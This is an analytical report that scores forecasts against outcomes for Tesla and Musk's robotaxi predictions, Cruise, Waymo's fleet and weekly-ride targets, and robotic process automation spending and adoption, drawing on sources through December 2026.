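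In October 2023 a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after finding that the company had not been fully open about what happened, and Cruise halted its driverless operations everywhere. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi service, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. It had spent more than $10 billion by then. Brooks still sees the old cars around the Bay Area with their orange paint removed and people at the wheel. He guesses that GM is collecting data for a Level 3 system.

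GM's score depends on which part of its forecast is counted. The launch came three years late. The large-scale service that GM promised investors never arrived, so its delay can't be measured. GM also lost a stage of deployment it had already reached, which an assessment in the summer of 2023 would have missed.

### Musk's dates

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has repeatedly predicted when self-driving cars would arrive. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. The next month he tweeted that within two years an owner would be able to summon a Tesla from across the country, and that the car would charge itself on the way. Later in 2016 he promised a self-driving trip from coast to coast by the end of 2017. According to CleanTechnica, he said yes when asked whether this included charging.

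In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis (taxis with no driver in the car) on the road the following year. A software update would let customers' own cars work as robotaxis and earn money while their owners slept. That year he also called it "financially insane" to buy any other make. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) reports that for a decade, Tesla's standard answer to when customers' cars would drive unsupervised was "end of next year". At the October 2026 earnings call it became "middle of next year".

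The table sets the main forecasts by Musk and his executives against what had happened by early December 2026.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2015 | Complete autonomy | End of 2017 | Not yet in customers' cars; 9 years late so far |
| Jan 2016 | Owners can summon a car across the country | Jan 2018 | Nearly 9 years late so far |
| 2016 | Coast-to-coast drive, including charging | End of 2017 | Done about 8 years late, with people doing the charging |
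| Apr 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | End of 2020 | About 1,300; 6 years late so far |
| Jul 2025 | Robotaxis available to half the US population | End of 2025 | 11 months late so far |
| Oct 2025 | 500 or more robotaxis in Austin | End of 2025 | Probably reached in autumn 2026 |
| Late 2025 | Robotaxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston | End of 2025 | Driverless in three of the six by September 2026 |
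| Jan 2026 | Approval of FSD (Supervised) in Europe and China | Feb 2026 | Nine EU countries by October; Musk hopes for China in December |
| Early 2026 | Seven new robotaxi areas | End of 2026 | Seven new cities by December |
| Oct 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars | Mid-2027 | Open |

Tesla's forecasts since 2025 have been more modest, and it is missing them by months, where it used to miss by most of a decade. This is partly because the cars have improved and partly because expanding to seven new areas is much easier than building a car that anyone can summon from across a continent. The seven-area target, which Fortune (2026) reported in February, is the only one in the table that Tesla has met on time, if each city counts as an area.

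Musk forecast a million robotaxis for 2020. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package for him whose targets include a million robotaxis in operation, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

### Austin, and half the population

Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with 10 to 12 cars. An employee sat in the front passenger seat of each car, ready to intervene, and Tesla picked the first riders. A month later Musk told investors that the service would probably reach about half the US population by the end of the year. He had spoken of "hyper-exponential" growth, according to Reuters' *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026).

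Public evidence at the time pointed against this. Volunteers had been logging problems with FSD in their own cars, and Fortune (2025) reported that their tracker showed a critical disengagement (the driver taking over to avoid danger) about every 340 miles. The volunteers weren't a random sample, and the Austin cars probably had newer software. But at that rate, someone would have to take over a taxi that covers 170 miles a day every other day, so the software would have had to improve enormously in five months to run without anyone in the car.

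At the end of 2025 the service covered Austin, a metropolitan area with less than 1% of the country's people, so the outcome was less than 2% of the forecast. Someone from Tesla still sat in the front seat on customers' rides. In October Musk had predicted 500 or more cars in the Austin area by the end of the year. Brooks notes that by November Musk was talking about doubling a fleet of roughly 30.

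Tesla began offering rides with no monitor in January 2026, but there were very few for months. A new Texas rule forced Tesla to disclose the size of its fleet, and Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) put it at 59 vehicles in three cities that June. In July Tesla reported 2.5 million miles with paying customers, but only 380,000 of those were without a monitor. Its shares fell almost 10% the next day. By then the service had reached a handful of cities in Texas and Florida, often only their outskirts.

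Then the numbers took off.

| Date in 2026 | Total miles with no monitor in the car |
|---|---|
| Late July | 380,000 |
| 3 September | 1 million |
| End of September | about 2 million |
| 2 December | 10 million |

The September figures come from James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, and 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割"旧故事"，马斯克回应"FSD入华*. Kothari wasn't sure whether Tesla's 10 million miles, in the last row, included miles with a monitor. In June the CleanTechnica reader had predicted that Tesla would soon boast of 10 million robotaxi miles without mentioning that most came from cars with drivers in the San Francisco area. 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), citing Tesla's safety report, says the miles were driverless.

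The arithmetic supports Tesla here. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) gives 558,000 driverless miles for the company's best week up to mid-October, or about 80,000 a day. *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (IT之家, 2026) puts the rate in early December at 230,400 a day, almost three times higher. Steady growth between those two rates would bring the total from 2 million at the end of September to between 9 and 10 million.

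By December the service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, with more than 1,300 vehicles according to a volunteer tracking site. The two states together have about 16% of Americans, so even serving everyone in both would get Tesla less than a third of the way to half the population. IT之家 reports that enthusiasts found parts of the newly enlarged Austin area where they couldn't order a ride. In October Musk said that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", after a week in which Tesla drove more driverless miles than Waymo in Austin. Lambert notes that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's average from the spring, and that across the country Waymo was driving about seven times as far as Tesla.

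Some skeptics have had to revise their opinions too. In January 2026 Brooks thought the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, was "years away from any realistic deployment". The Cybercab began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September.

Safety is harder to judge because Tesla supplies most of the evidence. EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, nearly all driven with a monitor aboard, and compared this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers. The comparison is too harsh on Tesla because people don't report every minor collision to the police, but Tesla made a fairer one difficult by redacting its crash descriptions. In July, Tesla's head of AI celebrated a clean record over 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles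 with 'zero notable incidents'*, 2026), but an ordinary driver would probably also cover that distance without a police-reported crash. The record up to 18 October is better evidence, with no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists in about 3 million driverless miles.

The private driverless car is the part of the original promise still unfulfilled. In November Tesla invited some customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990, plus $299 a month for the driving software. On 3 December Musk told shareholders that the company would sell "a few" that month and more in 2027. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) explains the cautious start. Tesla's staff currently move stuck cars remotely, and the software that would let owners do it isn't finished. Under SAE's definitions, a person who moves a car remotely is driving it. American safety regulators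 have also sent Tesla 21 questions about how it certified a car with no pedals. If the first few buyers get cars that drive them around, Tesla will have sold a private driverless car about nine years after Musk's first date, though the car probably won't drive across the country to reach its owner.

### Explanations for the delays

In July 2026 Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, blamed regulation, telling analysts that the rules differ from city to city. California does require a monitor in Tesla's taxis, and most of its driverless cars are in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions. But regulation can't explain why there were only 59 cars in Texas a year after the launch. Before that launch Musk had contrasted Waymo's city-by-city approach with Tesla's "general solution that works anywhere", which implied that local conditions would hardly matter.

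In 2021, Musk wrote that he hadn't expected self-driving to be so hard, and that it required solving a large part of AI for the real world. Ford gave a more financial reason when it gave up on Argo AI, saying that profitable driverless cars on a large scale were still a long way off. Gizmodo Australia named two obstacles in 2021, proving that the cars were reliable and persuading governments, and noted that both had existed five years earlier. Forecasters already knew about these problems but expected to get past them much faster than they did.

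Musk also argues that ambitious dates are useful in themselves. At the TED conference in 2022 he said that he sets the most aggressive internal schedule he can, because work expands to fill the time available and projects hardly ever finish early. He may be right that tight deadlines make engineers work faster. Tesla went from 380,000 driverless miles to 10 million in under five months, and Kothari describes its early growth as substantially faster than Waymo's. But it is impossible to know whether a company with modest deadlines would have reached 10 million miles sooner or later than Tesla did. A deadline of "next year" also seems unlikely to hurry anyone after ten years of repetition.

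Even if the defense is right, it applies only to Tesla's internal deadlines. The company could have kept those aggressive for its engineers and given the public a date it was likely to meet. The public dates helped sell the software in advance, and Insurance Journal attributes Tesla's record market value almost entirely to Musk's promises about robots and driverless cars. The company was worth about $1.68 trillion on the day of the December meeting.

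Musk also complained in 2022 that the media report his wrong predictions and ignore the right ones. The complaint has some merit, and a fair assessment of his record would include both the seven new cities of 2026 and the million robotaxis that did not appear.

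## Waymo's forecasts and its driverless taxi service

In 2015 Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving car project, told the TED conference that his eldest son was 11 and due to take a driving test in four and a half years. His team was committed to making sure that didn't happen, according to MyJoyOnline's *Google wants self-drive cars by 2020*. Some carmakers were gradually adding driver assistance, but Google's prototype was an electric pod with no steering wheel. Urmson was therefore aiming for a car that needed no driver by late 2019.

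By late 2019 the project had become Waymo, a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet. Its taxis were carrying a small number of people around the suburbs of Phoenix, usually with an employee behind the wheel. Teenagers elsewhere still needed a license to travel by car on their own. Urmson was describing an ambition, so it would be unfair to judge his remark strictly, but Waymo soon gave specific figures.

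### The Jaguar order

Waymo's *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (March 2018) promised up to 20,000 electric Jaguar I-PACEs "in the next few years", enough for about a million trips in a typical day. Waymo's partner, Jaguar Land Rover (2018), expected the cars to join the driverless fleet from 2020, with up to 20,000 built in the first two years of production. The forecast was therefore due in about 2022.

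The wording protects both companies, because "up to 20,000" is a maximum and a million trips a day is what the cars could carry, not what customers would book. It was still a bold estimate of capacity. A million trips a day from 20,000 cars is 50 per car, or one every 29 minutes around the clock, with charging and cleaning done between trips.

In October 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 cars of all models, a fifth of the 20,000 Jaguars it had forecast in 2018 for around the end of 2022. DiMauro (2026) reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that the company now wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. If it succeeds, it will reach the 2018 figure about five years late, and many of the cars won't be Jaguars.

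Jaguar Land Rover's 2018 announcement also included a more accurate forecast, that Waymo would launch a taxi service that year for members of the public with an app. Waymo launched one near Phoenix that December, with employees behind the wheel. It opened rides with nobody in the driver's seat to the general public there in October 2020. The service was on time if rides with an employee behind the wheel count, and two years late otherwise.

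### One city at a time

Waymo needed several more years to open a second and third city to everyone, ending restricted access in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, according to its own timeline. Expansion then became more routine. The company maps the streets, tests its cars on them, admits a limited group of early riders and later lets anyone download the app. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo can sometimes go from mapping to paid rides in a few months, but that progress is much slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis.

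Waymo's promises also became narrower and more reliable. It said it would open its service in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and it did. This was a much easier forecast than the one about Jaguars, because the cars already worked elsewhere and the company controlled most of the remaining steps.

Waymo said it would open in ten new cities in 2026. TechCrunch's *Waymo’s co-CEO on the challenge of scaling robotaxis safely* (2025) lists Washington, Miami, Denver, Dallas, Seattle, Nashville and London, and Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026* adds San Diego, Detroit and Las Vegas. By 1 September Waymo had opened in nine new cities, but only five were among the ten it had named: Miami, Dallas, Nashville, Denver and San Diego. The other four were Orlando, Houston, San Antonio and Tampa.

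In *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, Herger (2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas on that date, although the accompanying table has 14 rows. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the company's map showed 15 American cities at the end of October, with 15 more "up next". The fifteenth city may only be San José, counted separately from San Francisco. Service in London and Tokyo had yet to begin.

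Waymo also made a broader promise that is harder to score. When it raised $16 billion in February 2026, it announced in *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) that it was "laying the groundwork" for taxi services in over 20 additional cities that year. An investor quoted in the announcement referred simply to expanding to 20 additional cities. Waymo had six metropolitan areas then and had added eight more by September, well short of 20 launches. But those eight plus the 15 "up next" make 23, so if groundwork is enough, Waymo has probably kept its promise.

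The area served in a "city" can also be quite small. In September, Waymo's service areas in Dallas, Houston, San Diego and Tampa covered about 50 square miles each, while San Francisco's covered more than 330. Waymo expands these areas after launch. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes one such expansion in late October, which extended service in Los Angeles down the coast to Torrance and nearly doubled coverage on the east side of Orlando. A city's launch date also depends on which riders are counted. Orlando opened to early riders in February and to everyone in April.

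### A million rides a week

In October 2025 Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, told an audience to expect a million trips a week by the end of 2026. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) repeated the target, and in February 2026 Mawakana raised it slightly, to more than a million paid rides a week in the United States alone.

The target of a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026 was reasonable when she set it. Oh reports in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* that Waymo provided 50,000 a week in May 2024 and 500,000 in March 2026, so the number doubled about every six and a half months. At that pace, Waymo would have passed a million in October 2026, two months before the deadline.

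Waymo has not published a higher ride count since March. On Alphabet's July earnings call, its chief executive discussed Waymo's new vehicle but gave no ride count (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). The best substitute comes from the California Public Utilities Commission, which requires taxi companies to report their rides. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the commission's third-quarter data. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, its busiest month there, or about 357,000 a week.

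Herger lists more than 2,100 Waymo cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles at the start of that month, so each gave at most about 24 rides a day on average. If all 4,000 cars in the country were as busy, the national total would be roughly 680,000 rides a week, but cars in newly opened cities are probably less busy. The forecaster FutureSearch expects Alphabet to report about 650,000 rides a week early next year.

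Herger's own estimate is much higher, at 4 million rides a month, or more than 900,000 a week. It counts 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco area alone, but according to the regulator's data, that was the total for all of California in an average month that spring. The estimate is therefore too high by nearly the number of rides in Los Angeles.

| | 2018 plan, due about 2022 | Autumn 2026 | Goal for the end of 2026 |
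|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 20,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Rides a week | 7 million | up to 680,000 | 1 million |
| Rides per car per day | 50 | up to 24 | 18 |

The goal of 8,000 cars comes from *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). With that many cars, Waymo would need only 18 rides a day from each to reach a million rides a week. But it would have to double its fleet in about ten weeks and find customers for the new cars just as fast. Waymo has a few weeks left to reach the target but will almost certainly miss it. The ratio of result to forecast is 0.5 using the company's latest figure and closer to 0.7 using the estimate from California.

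Waymo is doing far better than in 2018, but it still provides less than a tenth of the million rides a day it once forecast. Its later forecast was a million rides a week, a cut of six-sevenths that anyone who remembered only "a million rides" could miss.

### Freeways

Part of the shortfall has an identifiable cause. In May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways, and it didn't return to them until the end of July, and then only gradually. Its weekly rides in California moved like this:

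| 2026 | Rides a week in California |
|---|---|
| April | 330,400 |
| June | about 315,000 |
| July and August | about 288,000 |
| September | about 357,000 |

Hubbard thinks the dip fits the freeway pause, but something else, perhaps ordinary summer demand, probably also contributed. Ridership was lower in July and August than in June, even though freeways were closed to Waymo for all of June and had begun to reopen by August. September ridership was only 8% above April's, so even setting aside the summer dip, California's growth had slowed well below the pace required to reach the million-a-week target.

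Waymo's freeway trouble returned in November, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned its cars from the state's freeways because they had driven into work zones. Waymo paused freeway rides in every market. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports both the ban and the pause, and quotes the phrase "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban came in the last six weeks of the period that Mawakana's forecast covers.

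Waymo's overall safety record is good. It reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, down from 291, while driving 18% more miles, and the regulator counts any contact, however minor. The company calculates that its cars had 90% fewer serious-injury crashes across 127 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. But regulators act on particular failures, so a company with a good average can still be banned. Work zones, for example, make up a tiny share of all driving, so a car can handle them badly without much effect on its overall crash rate. A forecast that extrapolates from ride counts doesn't account for the risk of a ban.

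### What the rides cost

California's data also show that Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their miles in the state in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. They drove 33.3 million miles and gave 4.08 million rides in the third quarter, or about 8.2 miles per ride, 4.25 of them with a passenger. In the second quarter they drove about 6.7 miles per ride.

Hubbard's possible explanations are that Waymo added cars faster than it gained customers, sent cars into areas it was preparing to open, or spread them less efficiently while freeway service was only partly restored. The last two problems would be temporary. A surplus of cars would be more serious, because Waymo plans to add 16,000 more in 2027.

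Empty miles also take up staff time. Waymo logged 161,824 remote assistance stops in the quarter, or about 4 per 100 rides, up from about 3.3 in the earlier quarter. The increase came from more driving per ride, since the rate per mile was the same in both quarters, at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles.

One stop every 200 miles or so is much rarer than "every few miles," which Brooks gave as the common belief. It comes to around 1,760 stops a day across the state. If each took a remote worker five minutes (an invented figure), the day's work would fill about 18 eight-hour shifts, for some 44,000 rides. So in normal conditions, remote advice probably costs far less than drivers would. However, the count covers stops, so it may leave out questions that staff answer before a car has to stop.

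Other human work adds to Waymo's costs. Brooks describes an app called Honk, which tow-truck drivers use to find cars that need collecting and through which Waymo pays people around $20 for tasks like closing a door that a passenger left open. Staff also clean the cars and plug them in. A human taxi driver does most of this for no extra pay.

Alphabet does not report Waymo's results separately, so outsiders cannot tell how its costs compare with its fares. Waymo is part of a division called Other Bets, which also holds Alphabet's drone delivery and drug discovery businesses. In the third quarter the division took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. Some of that loss is unrelated to taxis, but the results make it unlikely that Waymo was already making money from driverless rides. Waymo took out its first loan, for $5 billion, in October.

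### The San Francisco power cut

A driverless fleet that usually needs little remote help can suddenly need a lot. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as California drivers do, but a car sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars waited at busy intersections, and other Waymos lined up behind them and blocked the way. The company paused its service in the area and directed the cars to park.

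Waymo explained three days later that it had adopted the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and that it was now giving cars information about power cuts so they could go through dark signals more decisively. Brooks interprets this as Waymo removing a safety check because it didn't have enough people to carry it out. Both accounts can be true. The check was a reasonable precaution for a few hundred cars, but it became a hazard at around a thousand because the city's cars all faced the same problem at once.

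Hiring more remote staff would not fully solve this. To cover a blackout, Waymo would need many more people than on an ordinary day and would have to pay them to wait. Brooks also worries that an earthquake could take down the mobile network that the Honk workers rely on. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other first responders to deal with its cars, but they would also be busy in an emergency.

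### Does a car with helpers count as driverless?

Waymo's cars meet SAE's Level 4 even with remote advice, but Brooks judges them by the 2018 meaning of "self-driving", so he hasn't conceded that his forecast of no such service before 2032 was wrong. The counts of remote stops support Waymo's claim to autonomy on most ordinary trips, since a car that drives 200 miles between such stops is autonomous even though it occasionally gets help. Brooks has the better case about the service as a whole, because the power cut showed that it can't run without its staff when something unusual happens across a whole city. He thinks that how often people have to intervene will decide whether driverless taxis are profitable, and in California that rate did not improve between the spring and summer of 2026.

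In *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, Tidmarsh (2026) reports an analysis by the data firm Gridwise, which found that Los Angeles ride-hailing drivers have been working and earning less since Waymo arrived. Other things changed over the same period, including protests that reduced ridership in the summer of 2025, so the figures don't prove that Waymo was the cause. If it was, driverless taxis have begun to affect jobs in at least one city, while Waymo is still losing money on them and they still can't use the freeway.

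## Robotic process automation: spending forecasts and office work

While carmakers were promising driverless cars, banks, insurers and phone companies were buying robotic process automation (RPA), a much simpler technology in which scripts operate other programs through their screens. Analysts published forecasts of RPA spending almost every year and later counted what customers had spent, so these forecasts are easier to score than the expert-system forecasts of the 1980s.

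### One invoice

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice as a PDF, and a clerk has to check it against the company's order and arrange payment. A script for the job might run like this (the example is invented):

1. Open the accounts inbox and save the attachment from any message with "invoice" in the subject.
2. Copy the invoice number from the top right corner of the page, the order number from the line below it, and the amount next to the word "Total".
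3. Log in to the purchasing program, paste the order number into the search box and press Enter.
4. Compare the amount on the order with the amount on the invoice.
5. IF they match, open the accounting program, fill in the payment form and click "Submit".
6. IF they don't match, move the invoice to a folder for a clerk.

These are ordinary actions for RPA, and *The robots are ready. Are you?*, Deloitte's report on its 2017 survey, lists most of them among RPA's abilities. The script uses the same screens as the clerk, so it can work with old programs that software cannot access any other way. The analyst firm Gartner (2018) said that customers were adopting RPA as a "quick and easy fix".

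Every step of the script depends on something that somebody else can change. If the supplier redesigns its invoice and puts the date in the top right corner, the script copies the date in place of the correct entry and continues. If an update to the accounting program moves the "Submit" button or adds a pop-up window, the script may click on nothing or stop. A clerk would adapt to either change in seconds.

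Vendors have worked for years to make robotic process automation (RPA) cope with changes to screens and documents. UiPath, the best-known vendor, says its first major product in 2013 could find a small image, such as a picture of a button, inside a larger one. VentureBeat reported that by 2022 newer tools could use machine learning to find the invoice number on a form. That helps with redesigned documents, but the RPA vendor Laiye (2026) still lists "frequent failures from UI changes" (changes to screens) among the industry's persistent problems. Laiye is promoting a product meant to fix these problems, but it has little reason to invent a weakness in its own field.

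RPA scripts need upkeep, and buyers tended not to plan for it. UiPath complains in *Why RPA deployments fail* that customers expect the robots to keep running without support. Naviant's *Centralized Automation, Resiliency, and Low-Maintenance Bots Pave the Way to RPA Success* reports a 2019 study by the research firm Forrester, in which fewer than one in five firms were highly effective at keeping their automation resilient. Tricentis, which sells testing software, sponsored the study.

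Some of the damage takes longer to notice. In Forrester's *Ghost In The Machine?*, a technology manager describes several successful robots and a "hard lesson" learned when an employee left. The robot still followed the steps of the process, but nobody knew the reasons for them.

By this report's definition, the hypothetical script is autonomous for the invoices that match. People still handle the rest and repair the script. EY's *Get ready for robots* (2016) recommends a similar division, automating the lowest-value 70% of a process at first and leaving the remainder to staff.

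### Forecasts of spending

Forrester's estimate was that the RPA market would reach $2.9 billion by 2021. In September 2020 Gartner (2020) forecast software revenue of $1.89 billion for 2021. The outcome can be worked out from a release by Gartner (2022), which projected spending of $2.9 billion in 2022, 19.5% more than in 2021:

- 2021 spending = $2.9 billion ÷ 1.195 = about $2.4 billion

The table in the same release gives the figure as $2,389 million. Gartner's forecast, made only fifteen months before the end of 2021, was therefore too low, and Forrester's was too high by about the same amount.

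That verdict holds only if both firms meant the same market, and they probably didn't. The research firm Omdia counts RPA together with related "intelligent automation" products and expected $2.85 billion for 2021, almost exactly Forrester's original forecast. Forrester later put the 2021 market at $13.9 billion, in a count that includes the consultants who install and run the software. Dividing each figure by Forrester's original forecast gives 0.82 for Gartner's, 0.98 for Omdia's and 4.8 for Forrester's later one.

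The outcomes in the table below are all Gartner figures for software revenue or spending. They come from the releases above, Gartner (2019) and Gartner's *Market Share Analysis* (2024). The 2025 figure comes from Laiye, which quotes Gartner's June 2026 report on the market.

| Forecast | For | Amount | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, Nov 2018 | 2018 | $0.68bn | $0.85bn | 1.24 |
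| Gartner, June 2019 | 2019 | $1.3bn | $1.41bn | 1.09 |
| Gartner, Sept 2020 | 2021 | $1.89bn | $2.39bn | 1.27 |
| Forrester | 2021 | $2.9bn | $2.39bn | 0.82 |
| Gartner, Nov 2018 | 2022 | $2.4bn | $2.6bn | 1.08 |
| Gartner, Aug 2022 | 2022 | $2.85bn | $2.6bn | 0.91 |
| Gartner, Aug 2022 | 2023 | $3.35bn | $3.2bn | 0.95 |
| Forrester, 2022 (software only) | 2025 | $6bn | $3.9bn | 0.65 |

These forecasts were good compared with those of the 1980s, when vendors' sales of expert systems reached about a fifth of what analysts had predicted. Gartner's forecasts from 2018 to 2020 were all too low. The September 2020 forecast was too low largely because Gartner expected 12% growth that year, the first of the pandemic, while its later figures imply about 29%. Its two forecasts from 2022 were slightly too high.

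Gartner's best-looking forecast was accurate partly by luck. In November 2018 it forecast spending of $2.4 billion for 2022, which was within 10% of the actual figure. But it started from an estimate of $680 million for 2018, when spending was really $846 million, and assumed growth of about 37% a year, when the real rate was about 32%. These errors mostly cancelled out. If Gartner had started from the correct 2018 figure and kept its growth rate, it would have forecast about $3 billion and missed by more.

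### Forrester's $22 billion

In 2022, Forrester forecast that the robotic process automation (RPA) market would reach $22 billion in 2025. According to iTnews' *RPA market to reach $22 billion by 2025*, only $6 billion of that was for software, and the other $16 billion was for services to set up and run it. VentureBeat reported that about 60% of the services money would come from adding new automations to systems that customers already had. Most of the $22 billion was therefore a forecast of demand for consultants rather than for software that replaces office work.

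Gartner counts only software, so its figures can't be used to check the $16 billion. The software market ended up about a third below Forrester's forecast. Forrester also expected software growth to flatten in 2023 as customers moved to broader AI-driven suites, but the market grew by 22% that year. Growth was 18% in 2024, according to a Gartner report quoted in Process Excellence Network's *Gartner releases Magic Quadrant for robotic process automation (RPA)*, and fell to 9.1% in 2025. Forrester was right that growth would slow, but about two years early. The later slowdown should have helped the market reach Forrester's $6 billion, which makes the shortfall harder to explain.

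Reported outcomes can be revised too. Gartner first put the 2024 robotic process automation market at $3.8 billion. Its 2025 total of $3.9 billion, a 9.1% rise, implies that the 2024 market was about $3.6 billion, so Gartner must have revised its earlier figure. A reader who compared the two published totals without noticing the revision would think the market had grown by less than 3%.

Vendors and consultants favored the larger forecasts. In 2019 UiPath cited Forrester's estimate of $16.2 billion by 2023 and added that its chief executive, Daniel Dines, expected a larger market. Software revenue in 2023 was $3.2 billion. Forrester's estimate presumably included services, but UiPath did not say so. Deloitte's *Automation with intelligence* (2020) repeated a forecast that the market for technologies like RPA would grow by 40.6% a year to $25.66 billion by 2027. Software revenue would now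 have to rise more than sixfold in two years to reach that figure.

### Past the first few scripts

Spending can grow because many companies buy a little or a few buy a lot. Deloitte asked companies how many robots they used and counted companies with more than 50 as working "at scale".

| Survey | Respondents | Share with more than 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 424 | 3% |
| 2018 | 530 | 4% |
| 2019 | 523 | 8% |
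| 2020 | 441 | 13% |

The 2018 share comes from Deloitte's *The robots are waiting* and the sample size from Deloitte's *Robotic roll outs reap results*. The apparent doubling a year later is hard to interpret because Deloitte's *Number of organisations scaling automation doubles in 2019* (2019) counts "automations", including machine learning and language processing, where the earlier reports counted robots. Deloitte had predicted that 2020 would be the "breakout year". That year, 27% of respondents had no automations, 37% had between one and ten, and 23% had between 11 and 50, so half of the companies that had started were still at ten or fewer. Asked to rate how close their company was to an ideal automated one, executives gave an average of 4.24 out of 10 in 2019 and 4.41 in 2020.

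In 2017 Deloitte also forecast that RPA would reach "near-universal adoption" within five years if the current pace continued. At that point 53% of its respondents had started. The 2020 report puts the share that had implemented RPA at 78%, but that figure covers only the 320 respondents whose companies had already begun automating. It amounts to about 250 people, or 57% of all 441 respondents. Deloitte's *Organisations are getting closer to their digital ideal* (2022), based on 479 executives, gives 74%, possibly with the same narrower base. Either way, at least a quarter of the respondents to a survey about automation, run by a firm that sells it, had not implemented RPA when the five years were nearly up.

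Surveys of a wider group found far less:

- ESG's *Robotic Process Automation Trends* (2020) surveyed 658 senior IT decision makers at companies with at least 100 employees in North America and Western Europe. 13% said they were using robots in production to a significant extent and another 16% to a limited one.
- Omdia's survey in March and April 2021 found 11% using RPA or intelligent automation. Another 50% planned to by early 2022 and the remaining 39% in the year after that.

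Taken literally, the responses to Omdia's survey implied 100% adoption by early 2023, but Omdia said that vendors were years ahead of what the average company was ready for.

Gartner forecast in 2018 that 85% of large organizations would have some form of RPA by the end of 2022, and raised this to 90% two years later. Surveys of RPA adoption cover different populations, so the forecast cannot be checked precisely. It was also easy to meet, because a single script in one department counts. Respondents to a Deloitte survey most often blamed fragmented processes for their failure to expand RPA. A script that copies invoices does not work for a branch that handles them differently, so each variation needs another script, which also has to be maintained.

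Forrester's *The State Of RPA Maturity In Asia Pacific* reports a survey of 45 companies in six countries. More than half called the value they got from RPA "measurable" but not "significant", and the pandemic had not led established users to expand beyond their existing plans.

### Where the 30% to 50% failure rate came from

Articles about RPA often state that 30% to 50% of projects fail. The figure goes back to EY's 2016 paper for financial companies, in which its consultants wrote that they had seen "as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail". EY didn't say how many projects this covered or what counted as failure. According to the paper, companies often called EY in after a first attempt had gone wrong, so its consultants saw an unusual number of failed projects. The paper recommends better planning, with help from EY or a vendor.

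EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (November 2019) reports a failure rate of 30% to 50% as the finding of "an EY study". The figure had earlier been given as an impression and qualified with "as many as".

The true failure rate could still be between 30% and 50%. In Deloitte's 2017 survey, about 60% of companies that had implemented RPA said it had met or exceeded their hopes for cutting costs, which leaves about 40% disappointed. But only 32 companies answered that question, and a project that saves less than its sponsor hoped hasn't necessarily failed. The survey also missed projects abandoned before implementation. The 30% to 50% figure is plausible, but it is a consultant's recollection and shouldn't carry much weight as a base rate.

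### A robot for every person

Claims about workers were much bolder than the spending forecasts and harder to check. For example, UiPath's slogan, "a robot for every person", had no date and left unclear whether each person had to use the robot, so it can't be proven wrong.

For *A Robot for Every Worker*, a sponsored white paper from the research firm IDC, Ward-Dutton, Fleming and O'Brien (2020) asked 95 decision makers who already used RPA whether it would eventually apply to everyone in their organization. Of these, 27% thought it would as it stood, 15% thought it would with AI added, and 58% said it never would. Ward-Dutton and colleagues blame a "process-first mindset", in which managers look for one big task to automate and overlook the many small ones that add up. Their survey of workers gives this some support, as 71% were happy about at least some aspect of automating their routine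 tasks. But the skeptical managers may simply have looked at the costs. The workers' most common complaint was having to switch between programs, and only 20% of those who made it thought that automating it would be of high value to them. Among workers with RPA experience, only 11% had built a robot by themselves that was in regular use.

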